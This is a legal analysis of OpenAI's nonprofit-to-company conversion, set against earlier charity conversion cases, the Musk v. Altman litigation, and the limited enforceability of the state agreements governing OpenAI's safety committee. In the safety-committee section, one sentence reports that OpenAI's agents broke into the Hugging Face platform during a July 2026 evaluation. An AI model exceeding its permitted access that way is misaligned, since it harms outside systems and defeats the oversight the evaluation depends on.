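The statute also made the attorney general's job easier. According to Healio's *N.Y. AG halts MEETH sale* (1999), Eliot Spitzer, then the attorney general, accused the board of breaching its duties and wasting charitable assets, and asked for an injunction. Fried heard that request together with the hospital's petition. Because the hospital needed approval, it lost when it failed to justify the sale, and Spitzer did not have to prove that any director had broken the law.

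Prior approval is much less useful if the charity has already carried out most of its plan. Before it went to court, the hospital had ended its training programme for new specialists and applied to state health officials for permission to close. If it had already closed, the court could hardly have reopened it by refusing approval. A judge reviewing OpenAI in 2025 would have had a similar problem, because the nonprofit had transferred its technology and staff six years earlier.

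### Blue Cross of Missouri after the fact

Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri was a nonprofit and the state's largest provider of managed health care. In 1994 it moved most of its business into a new for-profit subsidiary, RightCHOICE, and sold about a fifth of the subsidiary's shares to the public for $38 million. Blue Cross kept the rest, which carried ten votes each. The state's insurance director approved the plan eight days after Blue Cross formally filed it.

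A year later his department began to suspect that Blue Cross had in effect become a for-profit company. Blue Cross's premium revenue had fallen from $842 million in 1993 to $82 million in 1995, although Blue Cross said the 1995 figure would have been $168 million under its earlier accounting method. RightCHOICE had earned more than $50 million in two years and paid no dividends. Blue Cross had also removed most of its nonprofit purposes from its articles of incorporation, and the department learned this only through a subpoena in another matter.

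In March 1996 the department offered to settle for about $97 million. Blue Cross instead sued for a declaration that it owed nothing, and the attorney general responded with a claim that could have led to Blue Cross's dissolution. The trial judge, Thomas Brown, ruled for Blue Cross in September but largely reversed himself in December, finding that it had exceeded its authority as a nonprofit. The Missouri Court of Appeals agreed in *Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri v. Jay Angoff* (1998).

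The appeals judges accepted that a nonprofit health insurer may own a for-profit business that supports its nonprofit work. They found that RightCHOICE did not, because it kept all its profits for its own growth. They rejected each of Blue Cross's main defences:

- **The state had approved the plan.** The judges answered that the state was not attacking the 1994 transaction, only the way Blue Cross had operated since. That also got around a Missouri rule protecting outsiders, such as the new shareholders, who acquire rights in a completed deal.
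- **The directors had used their business judgement.** The judges held that this protects only decisions within the corporation's legal powers.
- **Blue Cross needed capital to survive.** The judges held that this would not have made the structure legal even if it were true, and they did not believe it. RightCHOICE had told investors that cash from operations was "more than sufficient" before the reorganization. Afterwards it had $173 million available and no firm plans for it.

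OpenAI's structure resembles this one in some ways but differs in others that matter a great deal.

| | Blue Cross of Missouri | OpenAI's nonprofit | Whom the comparison helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business moved | 80 to 90 percent of its health plans | Substantially all its technology and all its staff, in 2019 | Critics |
| Share of the company | About 80 percent | 26 percent when the 2025 deal closed | Critics |
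| Control | About 95 percent of the votes | Appoints the directors; can halt model releases | Neither |
| What it gets from the company | Stock, but no dividends | Stock, a warrant and free services for its mission | OpenAI, if the Foundation uses them |
| Nonprofit purposes | Mostly deleted, then partly restored during the investigation | Kept, and the company has the same mission | OpenAI |
| Need for outside capital | Not supported by the evidence | Very large, because of the cost of computing power | OpenAI |
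| Official review | The insurance director's approval | More than a year of review by two attorneys general | OpenAI |
| Special legislation | Bars health service corporations from operating for profit | None for AI labs | OpenAI |

The control row matters most for OpenAI, which has relied heavily on the nonprofit's continued control. Blue Cross had nearly all the votes in RightCHOICE and still lost, because it did not use them to make the subsidiary serve its own nonprofit purposes. By the same reasoning, the Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI's directors would not be a complete defence, because a court would also look at how the Foundation had used that power.

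OpenAI could reply that running a lab safely is itself charitable work, so the company serves the mission even if it never pays a dividend. Blue Cross had a similar argument, since RightCHOICE provided health coverage. But Blue Cross had deleted its promise to serve the public and could not show that it needed the money. OpenAI is in a better position on both points.

The Missouri ruling is a fairly weak precedent. Blue Cross appealed it to the state's Supreme Court, but the parties agreed in their settlement, a copy of which is on Law Insider, to drop the appeal.

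### How Missouri repaired the deal

The first settlement, in September 1998, would have given a new health foundation 15 million RightCHOICE shares and $175,000 in cash. The trial court appointed a special master, Robert Russell, to examine it. He found that the foundation would not receive the full value of Blue Cross (*Court official challenges plan to create foundation from dissolution of Missouri Blues*, 1999) and advised the court not to approve the settlement as it stood.

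Consumer groups presented their objections at his hearings, and the state and Blue Cross then worked with them on a new version. Relias Media's *Missouri Blue Cross health care foundation is held out as national model* reports that the foundation would receive $12.8 million in cash along with the shares, which were worth about $200 million, and that Blue Cross would no longer have a say in how the foundation was run. The extra cash added only about 6 percent to the total, so independence from Blue Cross was probably the bigger gain.

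Even so, Elfrink (1999) reported in *Blue Cross/Blue Shield Agreement with Attorney General May be Rejected* that Judge Brown was expected to reject the agreement. The law firm Lewis Rice, which represented Blue Cross, says the state's Supreme Court then ruled that the trial court's approval was "neither required nor permitted". The settlement closed on 30 November 2000, according to the Springfield Business Journal, more than six years after the insurance director approved the original plan.

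The delay benefited the foundation, which Lewis Rice says eventually received far more for its shares than a court-appointed receiver's experts had expected from an immediate sale. But nobody restored the nonprofit insurer. RightCHOICE took over what remained of Blue Cross's business and in January 2002 merged into WellPoint, which was by then also trying to buy CareFirst.

A similar remedy at OpenAI might move the Foundation's shares to an independent charity, as the coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation had asked. Unwinding the company itself would be much harder. Missouri's judges had to consider investors who had paid $38 million for shares, while OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round five months after its recapitalization.

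### Empire Blue Cross, where the state took the money

A court is a weaker check when the legislature has already decided what counts as fair. Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield, a nonprofit insurer in New York, lost about $800 million and half its subscribers between 1986 and 1995. In 1999 it proposed to become a for-profit company and give its full value to a new health foundation. The state insurance superintendent approved, but Attorney General Eliot Spitzer objected that state law prohibited the conversion, and Empire dropped the plan.

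In January 2002 the legislature set the foundation's share at 5 percent and directed the other 95 percent to a state-controlled fund, mainly for health workers' pay and public health programmes. City Limits reported that the plan was negotiated in secret and passed in a midnight vote. Insurance Journal (2005) put the state's expected revenue at up to $4 billion, which would leave roughly $200 million for the foundation.

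The legislators also gave Empire's directors immunity and declared that any plan the superintendent approved would be "fair and reasonable" and would promote Empire's purposes, which are the two parts of the section 511 test. A judge could no longer apply that test, which the hospital sale had failed, and could review only whether the superintendent had acted arbitrarily.

As attorney general, Spitzer now had to defend the state's law in court. Horwitz and Fremont-Smith (2005) point out in *The Common Law Power of the Legislature* that the legislature had made itself the main beneficiary of the conversion and that the attorney general defended the state rather than the public interest. New York's highest court allowed some of Empire's subscribers to sue because neither Spitzer nor Empire's board was free to protect the charity's assets.

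The subscribers still lost in the top court in 2005. Judge Read, writing for the court, held that the law had not taken Empire's property, since Empire could have chosen not to convert. She also found that spending the money on health workers and public health suited an insurer that had begun as a way to finance hospitals. Two lower courts had accepted the argument that the law gave Empire an unconstitutional exclusive privilege, but the top court rejected it because the legislature remained free to let other insurers convert.

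The decision is reasonable as constitutional law, but it does not show that the charity got a good deal. The court had to decide whether the legislature could send the money to the state, but did not have to compare that with Empire's own plan to give all of it to a foundation. California's interest in OpenAI was much smaller. California obtained a promise that the company would stay in the state, but no share of the nonprofit's wealth.

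### Why no judge reviewed OpenAI's deal

Neither Delaware nor California requires a judge to approve a transaction like OpenAI's. Even California's hospital law leaves the decision to the attorney general. Once both attorneys general had agreed not to object, nobody needed a court order. OpenAI could have asked a California court to approve the deal under the state's self-dealing rules, but it had little reason to risk a refusal.

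New York's present law might not have produced a hearing either. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Not-for-Profit Corporation Law Section 511-A*, a solvent charity can seek approval from the attorney general instead of a judge, unless the attorney general thinks a court should decide. The attorney general must still apply the same two-part test and find that the deal promotes the charity's purposes, whereas an agreement not to sue requires no such finding.

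A hearing on OpenAI would have produced sworn evidence. In the Manhattan case, the hospital's minutes of a meeting where twenty doctors spoke filled one page, but a court order then produced 26 pages of staff notes. OpenAI's directors would have had to say under oath who negotiated for the nonprofit, whether they had sought looser profit caps, and what their advisers thought the old claim was worth. Much of what the public knows about Altman's investments came out at the trial of Musk's suit in 2026, after the deal had closed.

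The judge would also have had to give reasons publicly. OpenAI would have had a much better argument than the hospital, because it kept its mission and needed enormous amounts of capital, and it might well have won. But even a ruling in its favour would have answered legal questions that the private settlements left open for the next AI charity.

A public hearing could expose forecasts and technical plans, although judges can seal sensitive documents. It would also need someone to argue against the deal. If OpenAI and both states had asked for approval together, the judge would have heard only from people who wanted it. Missouri's special master is a good model here, since he had no stake in the settlement and heard from its critics.

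Delay would have been the larger problem. The Manhattan judge ruled 73 days after the hospital filed its petition. If OpenAI had filed on 10 October 2025, when it first notified California, the same timetable would have led to a decision on 22 December, almost eight weeks after the deal closed. A dispute over a $500 billion company would probably have taken longer, and an appeal longer still. The delay would have mattered because investors had made some of their money conditional on the new structure.

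The Empire case suggests a way to limit that cost. Rather than try to stop the November 2002 stock sale, the subscribers asked the trial court to have the state's comptroller hold the proceeds until the case was decided, and the court agreed. A judge could have let OpenAI's deal close in the same way and held back only the shares in dispute. If the two sides had disagreed over 5 percent of the company, for example, the judge would have set aside about $25 billion in stock while the new investment went ahead.

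## Who else can sue, and what Musk v. Altman decided

A court can hold back disputed shares only after someone with the right to sue brings a case. After both attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization, any challenge had to come from a private person. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, had been suing since 2024. His case went to trial in April 2026, and he lost because he had sued too late.

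### Why most people cannot enforce a charity's purpose

If every beneficiary of OpenAI's charity could sue, anyone on earth could take its directors to court, including people with opposite ideas of what benefits humanity. A competitor that wanted to tie up the lab in litigation could easily find one of them to act as plaintiff. Courts prevent this by leaving enforcement mostly to the attorney general.

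Even people who know a charity well usually have no right to sue. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees argued in a brief in Musk's case that the organisation had abandoned its nonprofit roots, but the brief gave them no control over the claims.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the case in federal court in Oakland, explained in her ruling of 15 January 2026 how California law came to let people other than the attorney general sue (FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Until 1964, only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, meaning property held for a charitable purpose. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a minority of the college's trustees objected to turning it into a school of conventional medicine. The California Supreme Court let them sue because they had a "sufficient special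 interest" in the trust. The court wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public, but trustees are few and already have a duty to manage the charity's affairs. Justice Traynor added in passing that donors who direct their gifts to particular purposes also have an interest.

A California appeals court applied that idea to a donor in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). The donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery to support basic research. If the university did not meet the gift's conditions, the money was to go to another medical school. The donor sued, alleging that the university had not hired a qualified person. The university replied that only the attorney general could enforce the gift. The court let the donor's case proceed.

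The *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow though it is not legislation, changed in the same direction. The 1959 edition expressly denied the settlor, the person who creates a trust, the right to sue, but section 94 of the third edition, from 2012, expressly grants it, partly to improve enforcement and partly to honour donors' reasonable expectations.

The exception for donors is narrow, because under the *Restatement* a gift for a charity's "general purposes" does not create a trust. Someone who gives $100 without conditions therefore probably has nothing to enforce. The donors best placed to sue are those who gave enough to negotiate terms, and those terms may not match what the public needs. Musk claimed, for example, that he gave on condition that OpenAI's technology would be open source. If the board later decided that open release was dangerous, it might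 have to choose between the donor's condition and the mission.

Under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, those who may sue over a breach of a nonprofit's charitable trust include the nonprofit itself, its officers and directors, anyone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general. The attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue on the state's behalf. Private plaintiffs must notify the attorney general, who may then join the case.

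Outsiders have less ability to sue in Delaware, where only members can sue on a charity's behalf, as Aprill and colleagues noted. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 soon left the board and so lost any right to sue as members. That left only the attorney general and the sitting directors able to sue for the charity, and a suit would have challenged those directors' own decisions.

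| Who wants to sue | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| Sitting director | Yes | Yes, if directors are also the members |
| Former director | Only with another interest in the assets | Not as a member, if membership ends with the seat |
| Donor who attached conditions | Yes, on Gonzalez Rogers's reading | Not on the charity's behalf |
| Donor who gave for general purposes | Probably not | Not on the charity's behalf |
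| Member of the public | Only with the attorney general's permission | No |

### The refusal of an injunction, and California's decision not to join

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that he withdrew that case in June without explanation and filed a new one in federal court in August. In November he asked Gonzalez Rogers to stop the conversion until a trial. Plaintiffs seeking such an order normally have to show that they are likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair.

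At a hearing in February 2025, the judge called it a "stretch" to claim irreparable harm to Musk. She also asked why he had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. According to Fortune (2025), she said it was "just a lot of money" to hand over "on a handshake". Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that Musk and Altman's relationship had been built on trust.

The judge refused the injunction in March because it was still unresolved whether a binding agreement existed. But she also indicated that if a trust existed, using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would cause significant and irreparable harm. Her two remarks about harm are compatible, because Musk could hardly show that he personally would suffer, while the public might lose something that no later payment could replace.

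The judge offered an early trial instead, and Toberoff said Musk would accept, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Atkins (2025) reported in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* that in April 2025 she scheduled the trial for March 2026 and put Musk's antitrust claims on hold indefinitely. In May she dismissed Musk's claim for breach of fiduciary duty but let his claims of fraud and unjust enrichment continue. The trial still came too late to affect the recapitalization, which closed in October 2025.

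California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025, without finding that its claims were weak. He had good reasons to stay out. He was already investigating OpenAI, and Musk ran a competitor and had bid for the nonprofit's assets two months earlier.

The case was much weaker without the attorney general. Nobody disputes that an attorney general may enforce a charitable trust, so if the attorney general had joined, much of the argument over Musk's right to sue would have been unnecessary. The attorney general also has much longer to sue than a donor does.

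### The order of January 2026

In a motion dated 17 October (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI asked for summary judgment to end the case without a trial. A judge grants summary judgment only if the important facts are not in dispute, and must read the evidence in the other side's favour. Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion, so her reasoning shows which of Musk's arguments could go to trial but not which were true.

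OpenAI argued that California courts had never adopted the newer *Restatement*'s rule on donors. The judge found that those courts routinely follow the *Restatement*'s updated provisions and had allowed donor suits even before the newer version appeared. She concluded that Musk had standing to sue both as the settlor and because he had a special interest in the trust.

OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had not given most of his money to the charity directly, but through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction immediately and gives up ownership, but can still recommend which charities receive the money. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 case in which a donor could not sue over the fees his fund charged. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because Musk was suing the charity that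 received his money, and because he had used his right to recommend it. She worried that the rule OpenAI proposed would leave many charitable gifts with no one to enforce them.

OpenAI's last argument on standing was that section 5142 did not apply to a Delaware corporation, because the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal affairs. The judge answered that this rule does not apply when another state has a closer relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI's assets, headquarters and alleged breaches were all in California.

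The point matters beyond Musk's case because OpenAI's lawyers had held back the same kind of objection in their dealings with Bonta. The ruling is the best indication so far of how a judge might decide how far California's attorney general can supervise Delaware charities. But it came from a federal trial judge in a donor's suit, so it doesn't settle that question or bind California's courts.

A charitable trust needs a purpose that the donor intended. OpenAI said Musk had made an ordinary gift for its general work. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit.

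Gonzalez Rogers noted that a gift can create a trust even when its condition matches what the charity already does, such as a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research." Whether Musk had attached his conditions was a question of fact for the trial.

Each side had evidence. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders committed to staying or to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they became a for-profit "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". But Musk had no signed agreement, and he had himself proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow".

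Musk had to sue for fraud within three years of when he discovered the facts or should have discovered them. He filed in August 2024, so OpenAI had to show that he knew or should have known by August 2021. OpenAI cited his testimony that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and documents Altman sent him in 2018 and 2019 about the capped-profit partnership.

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not learn the full extent until 2023. In a March 2019 message, Altman had told him that investors in the new company should "never expect a profit". Altman did not mention the size of the profit cap in that message, and the judge saw no evidence that he told Musk OpenAI had moved substantially all its assets out of the nonprofit. She decided that both accounts were plausible enough for a trial.

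The claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties also survived. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### The trial and the verdict

Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the trial, leaving two of his original 26 claims against OpenAI and its executives, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). The two were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. The claim against Microsoft depended on the claim for breach of charitable trust.

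Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that Musk said the defendants should give up $134 billion in total. In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that Altman leave the board. He also wanted to undo the for-profit structure. The defendants complained that the late changes disrupted their preparation, according to Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026). The changes made it harder to dismiss the suit as an attempt to get his money back, since an attorney general might ask for much the same remedies, but Musk still had an interest in weakening a competitor.

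Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into liability and remedies phases. She used an advisory jury, whose verdict guides the judge without binding her. Starting on 27 April, nine jurors heard eleven days of testimony from more than twenty witnesses. She excluded most evidence about AI safety because the case concerned an alleged breach of trust, so even a verdict on the merits would not have settled whether OpenAI's new structure makes AI safer.

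On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had filed both claims too late. It stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The American Bazaar reported that the cut-off was 5 August 2021 for breach of trust and 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment, three years and two years before Musk filed the federal suit. The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft, which he added later, was 14 November 2021.

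The judge accepted the verdict at once and dismissed all three claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict and promised a brief written ruling, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The remedies phase, which had already begun, stopped.

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's conversion was lawful, so OpenAI cannot fairly cite the verdict as approval of its structure. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it or whether Microsoft helped, so Musk cannot cite the January order as proof that he had a trust to enforce. The jury and judge also did not decide OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he tried to hire away its staff for a rival business.

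### How small steps start the clock

The result shows how a time limit works against anyone who challenges a gradual conversion. Each step below gave Musk some information about where OpenAI was going. The last column shows when a three-year limit would have expired if that step had been enough to start it.

| Step | What Musk knew then | Time to sue would end |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018: plan for a capped-profit partnership | Altman sent him draft terms | August 2021 |
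| March 2019: OpenAI announces it | Altman sent him a draft, and he asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no stake | March 2022 |
| July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion | The public announcement | July 2022 |
| September 2020: Microsoft licenses GPT-3 exclusively | He wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" | September 2023 |
| January 2023: Microsoft invests $10 billion | The public announcement | January 2026 |
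| October 2025: the recapitalization | The public announcement; he was already suing | October 2028 |

By August 2024, the first four periods had ended. But a suit in 2019 would have been very hard to win. The nonprofit still had control and its claim to profits above the caps, so OpenAI could have argued that the nonprofit had lost nothing. The nonprofit gave up that claim in 2025, six years after the transfer that made this possible.

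A plaintiff can try to treat each step as a separate wrong with its own time limit. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), a case about repeated overcharges on leased copiers, California's Supreme Court let a customer sue over recent charges even though it was too late to sue over earlier ones. Missouri's judges took a similar approach to Blue Cross, examining how it had operated since its reorganization but not the 1994 transaction itself.

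This approach suits an attorney general better than a donor. Musk made his last payment in September 2020, and the defendants argued that OpenAI had spent his donations years before the limit expired. If a donor's claim covers only the use of their own gift, a deal made after the gift is spent may not breach any obligation the donor can enforce. A donor who attached conditions to a gift in 2024 would have a stronger case against the 2025 recapitalization.

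Still, there are good reasons for time limits. Witnesses forget, and investors and employees eventually need to know that their shares are safe. Without a limit, a donor who suspected a breach could also wait to see whether the company succeeded before suing. A suit against OpenAI would have been worth little in 2019, when the business might have failed, but potentially $134 billion in 2026. Musk could have waited while others took the risk, and he had started a competitor in the meantime.

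The verdict therefore seems reasonable in Musk's case. He had been co-chair of the board, Altman sent him drafts, and his 2020 comment about Microsoft is hard to reconcile with his claim that he learned the truth only in 2023. An ordinary donor who read only the 2019 public announcement could argue much more convincingly that it revealed too little. The public is in a worse position, because the people it relied on to sue were running out of time to do so before most of the value or harm was visible.

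### Would the same limits bind an attorney general?

Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue a charity or its directors to enforce a charitable trust or recover charitable property. If a claim over OpenAI's 2019 transfer arose when OpenAI announced the partnership, the attorney general would have until March 2029 to sue.

Delaware law is less clear. Its Court of Chancery usually asks whether a plaintiff delayed unreasonably and whether the delay harmed the other side, and it treats the ordinary three-year limit as a guide. A judge might be more lenient with an official acting for beneficiaries who cannot sue, but investors who had relied on years of silence would have a strong counterargument.

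Ten years is long enough to see the results of a gradual conversion, and the evidence is now much better. James Rubinowitz, who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that the trial put the worst documents about OpenAI's governance permanently on the public record. But a longer limit helps only if the attorney general wants to sue. Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit, and then agreed not to object to the recapitalization.

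California's self-dealing rule shortens the time to sue once a charity has filed a written notice, and it is a fairer model for private suits too. Under a similar rule for conversions, OpenAI could have started a short filing period in 2019 by disclosing the profit caps, the valuation and the assets it was moving. Investors would have gained certainty quickly, and donors would have known what they had to challenge.

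### Where the appeal stands

On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because, he said, the result set a precedent for looting charities. That overstates the verdict's effect, since it set no rule about what a charity may do with its assets, although it may encourage charities to move gradually and wait.

Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. When someone knew enough to sue is largely a question of fact, and appeals judges rarely overturn findings of fact. Musk's best argument may concern procedure. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals judges would have to review Gonzalez Rogers's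 own findings, so a very brief written ruling could give Musk something to challenge.

Musk may also have to wait to appeal, because a party can normally do so only once the trial court has finished with the whole case, and his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, said he would ask the judge to let an appeal go ahead separately. On 1 July 2026 the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and everything else without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). No news outlet appears to have reported a filed appeal by early December.

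The court could still hear the antitrust claims, although Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, noted that the judge was sceptical of them. The claims concern competition between AI companies, so she could decide them all without considering whether OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its assets lawfully.

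## Conditions that bind the company after closing

With Musk's charity claims dismissed, the limits on OpenAI come mainly from two October 2025 documents, the MOU with the California Attorney General and Delaware's Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain matches nearly every substantive paragraph of the MOU with a corresponding one in Delaware's statement, except for California's terms on keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in the state.

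The table covers four questions about the main terms. Either attorney general can go to court over any of these terms, so the enforcement column lists who else could act.

| Term | Can anyone measure it? | Who judges compliance | Who else can enforce it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors through its Class N stock | Yes | Anyone who reads the PBC's certificate | The Foundation | When the Foundation gives up the stock |
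| Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | Poorly, because the scope is undefined | The PBC's directors | The Foundation, as a shareholder | No date |
| The SSC can halt model releases | Partly, because its contract is unpublished | The SSC | The Foundation, under the contract | No date |
| Two directors serve only on the nonprofit's board | Yes | Anyone | Nobody named | No date, but no minimum term for either director |
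| The PBC gives the Foundation free services | Partly; the test is what the Foundation "reasonably requires" | The Foundation's board | The Foundation | When the Foundation agrees to end it |
| The PBC reports to the public every year | Only whether a report appears | Nobody named | Nobody named | No date |
| OpenAI's leaders meet the states' lawyers | Yes | The attorneys general | Nobody named | No date |
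| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of major changes | Yes, for the timing | The attorneys general | Nobody named | No date |

### The legal force of the MOU

Attorney General Bonta's office promised in the MOU not to object to the recapitalization, relying on a list of "representations" by OpenAI. A representation is normally a statement of fact, not a promise, so OpenAI could argue that some paragraphs only described its plans. That argument looks weak because the list opens with "It is therefore agreed".

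The MOU has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. OpenAI agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court will resolve disputes under the MOU, so the company could hardly contest California's authority in those disputes, though it still could in other cases. Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI left out a material fact, he could still object, although a judge would be reluctant to undo a deal that investors have since relied on.

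The MOU also has weaknesses. Many of its duties fall on the PBC, but only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to it. If the PBC failed to publish its annual report, the attorney general's clearest claim would be against the nonprofit, which would have to use its power over the PBC's board to get the report published. The MOU has no penalties, no deadline for fixing a breach and no independent monitor. A later attorney general and OpenAI could agree to end it without a hearing or public notice.

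### Control that the Foundation can give away

The Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors and veto six kinds of decision only while it holds the Class N stock, which the Foundation's board may choose to give up.

The directors could not give the stock away, because their duties to the charity would still apply. But they could decide to sell it if an investor offered $40 billion and they concluded that the money would do more good as grants. If they had no personal interest in the sale and had studied the offer, a court might well defer to their decision under the business judgment rule. The attorney general would then have an MOU whose only private party no longer controlled the company.

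The MOU calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but not its power to remove them, which fits the other shareholders' limited right to remove some directors by a two-thirds vote. In its statement of November 2025, Not For Private Gain worried that shareholders could use this right against directors who put the mission first, but noted that the Foundation's own shares make such a vote harder to win. When the Foundation held 26 percent, removal needed about 90 percent of the other shares, and at 22.3 percent it needs about 86 percent. The Foundation can also choose the replacements, so for now this right weakens its control only slightly.

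A stock market listing is a larger uncertainty. The Foundation can veto the issuing of new shares that vote on directors, except Class B shares that the PBC issues to buy other companies. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract would survive a listing.

### Which decisions count as safety decisions

The PBC's certificate of incorporation allows directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues." This makes the rule harder to change than a policy, which the board could change at any meeting.

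Neither state's published terms define safety and security. The rule expressly covers everything the SSC decides, but its scope beyond that is debatable. If the PBC's board has $500 million to spend on either monitoring its models or advertising them, a broad reading makes the choice a safety decision, in which the directors must ignore the effect on profits, while a narrow reading makes it an ordinary budget decision. The directors choose which reading to apply, and the narrow one gives them more freedom. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

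The SSC can widen the rule's reach by taking up an issue, but it has to know about the issue first. This clause gives the chair a right only to information that management shares with the PBC's board, which excludes any problem management never reports to that board.

The SSC's powers come from an unpublished resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. Under the MOU, the SSC oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models. It can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even when a model's measured risk is within OpenAI's own limits, so it does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule.

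It is less clear whether the SSC can stop a training run or an internal test. "Mitigation measures" could include that, but the only drastic example in the text is halting a release. A model can do damage before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

A contract between the PBC and the nonprofit is meant to give the SSC an "effective approval right", consistent with its practice before the recapitalization. Outsiders don't know what the contract says or what the earlier practice was, but the attorney general has a right to see the contract, so California can enforce its terms. OpenAI must also send him any material amendment "promptly", which can be after the amendment is made. He gets advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but the MOU sets no minimum number of days.

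The Foundation's warrant could also affect the committee's judgement. Not For Private Gain argues that because the warrant pays out only after a very large rise in the share price, it rewards speed where the public might be better served by caution. Formally, SSC members must ignore the Foundation's gains as a shareholder. The incentive is probably weak in any single release decision, but nobody has explained how the members set it aside.

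The MOU requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC will use. But the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI does not bind the PBC, because the promise is not in the PBC's certificate.

### Directors, services and information

The clause on nonprofit-only directors is among the easiest to check, although the two states worded it differently. The Delaware Department of Justice says it requires two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not sit on the PBC's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 clearly meets that requirement. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, and OpenAI described the plan as moving an existing director off the company's board. Under a literal reading, a newcomer does not count. That reading would serve little purpose,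 though, since someone who has never sat on the company's board is likely to be more independent of it.

The condition on free services for the Foundation has the best mechanism for settling disputes, because the Foundation's board makes the final decision. But the board can also agree to end the arrangement, and the MOU doesn't require it to tell the attorney general first.

The duties to inform are weak. A report must "demonstrate" the PBC's progress toward its mission, which presumes there was progress, and the PBC chooses what goes in it. Members of a Foundation committee must be "available" to meet twice a year and senior PBC staff every quarter, so the state's lawyers have to request the meetings and know what to ask about. OpenAI must give them timely information, but the MOU does not require any publicly available record. Another clause commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures"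 to reduce risks to teenagers and others, a commitment that almost any measure would satisfy.

### Notice without a veto

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. That is one day more than California's general rule for charities requires. After 21 days the Foundation can go ahead unless a judge stops it.

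After receiving a complete notice of a merger, the attorney general would have three weeks to hire experts, obtain a valuation and persuade a judge to intervene. California's review of the 2025 recapitalization took a year and a half. The MOU helps a little, since the three weeks do not begin if the notice leaves out material facts. The attorney general can also hire experts to review these transactions, but not to check the other promises, and the nonprofit pays for them rather than the company that wants the deal.

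Several important events are missing from the list:

- The Foundation could relinquish its Class N stock. That ought to count as a change of control, but the MOU does not name it.
- The PBC could amend the mission-only rule for safety while leaving the wording of the mission alone. The Foundation would have to approve, but the duty to notify the state is unclear.
- The PBC could list its shares on a stock exchange.
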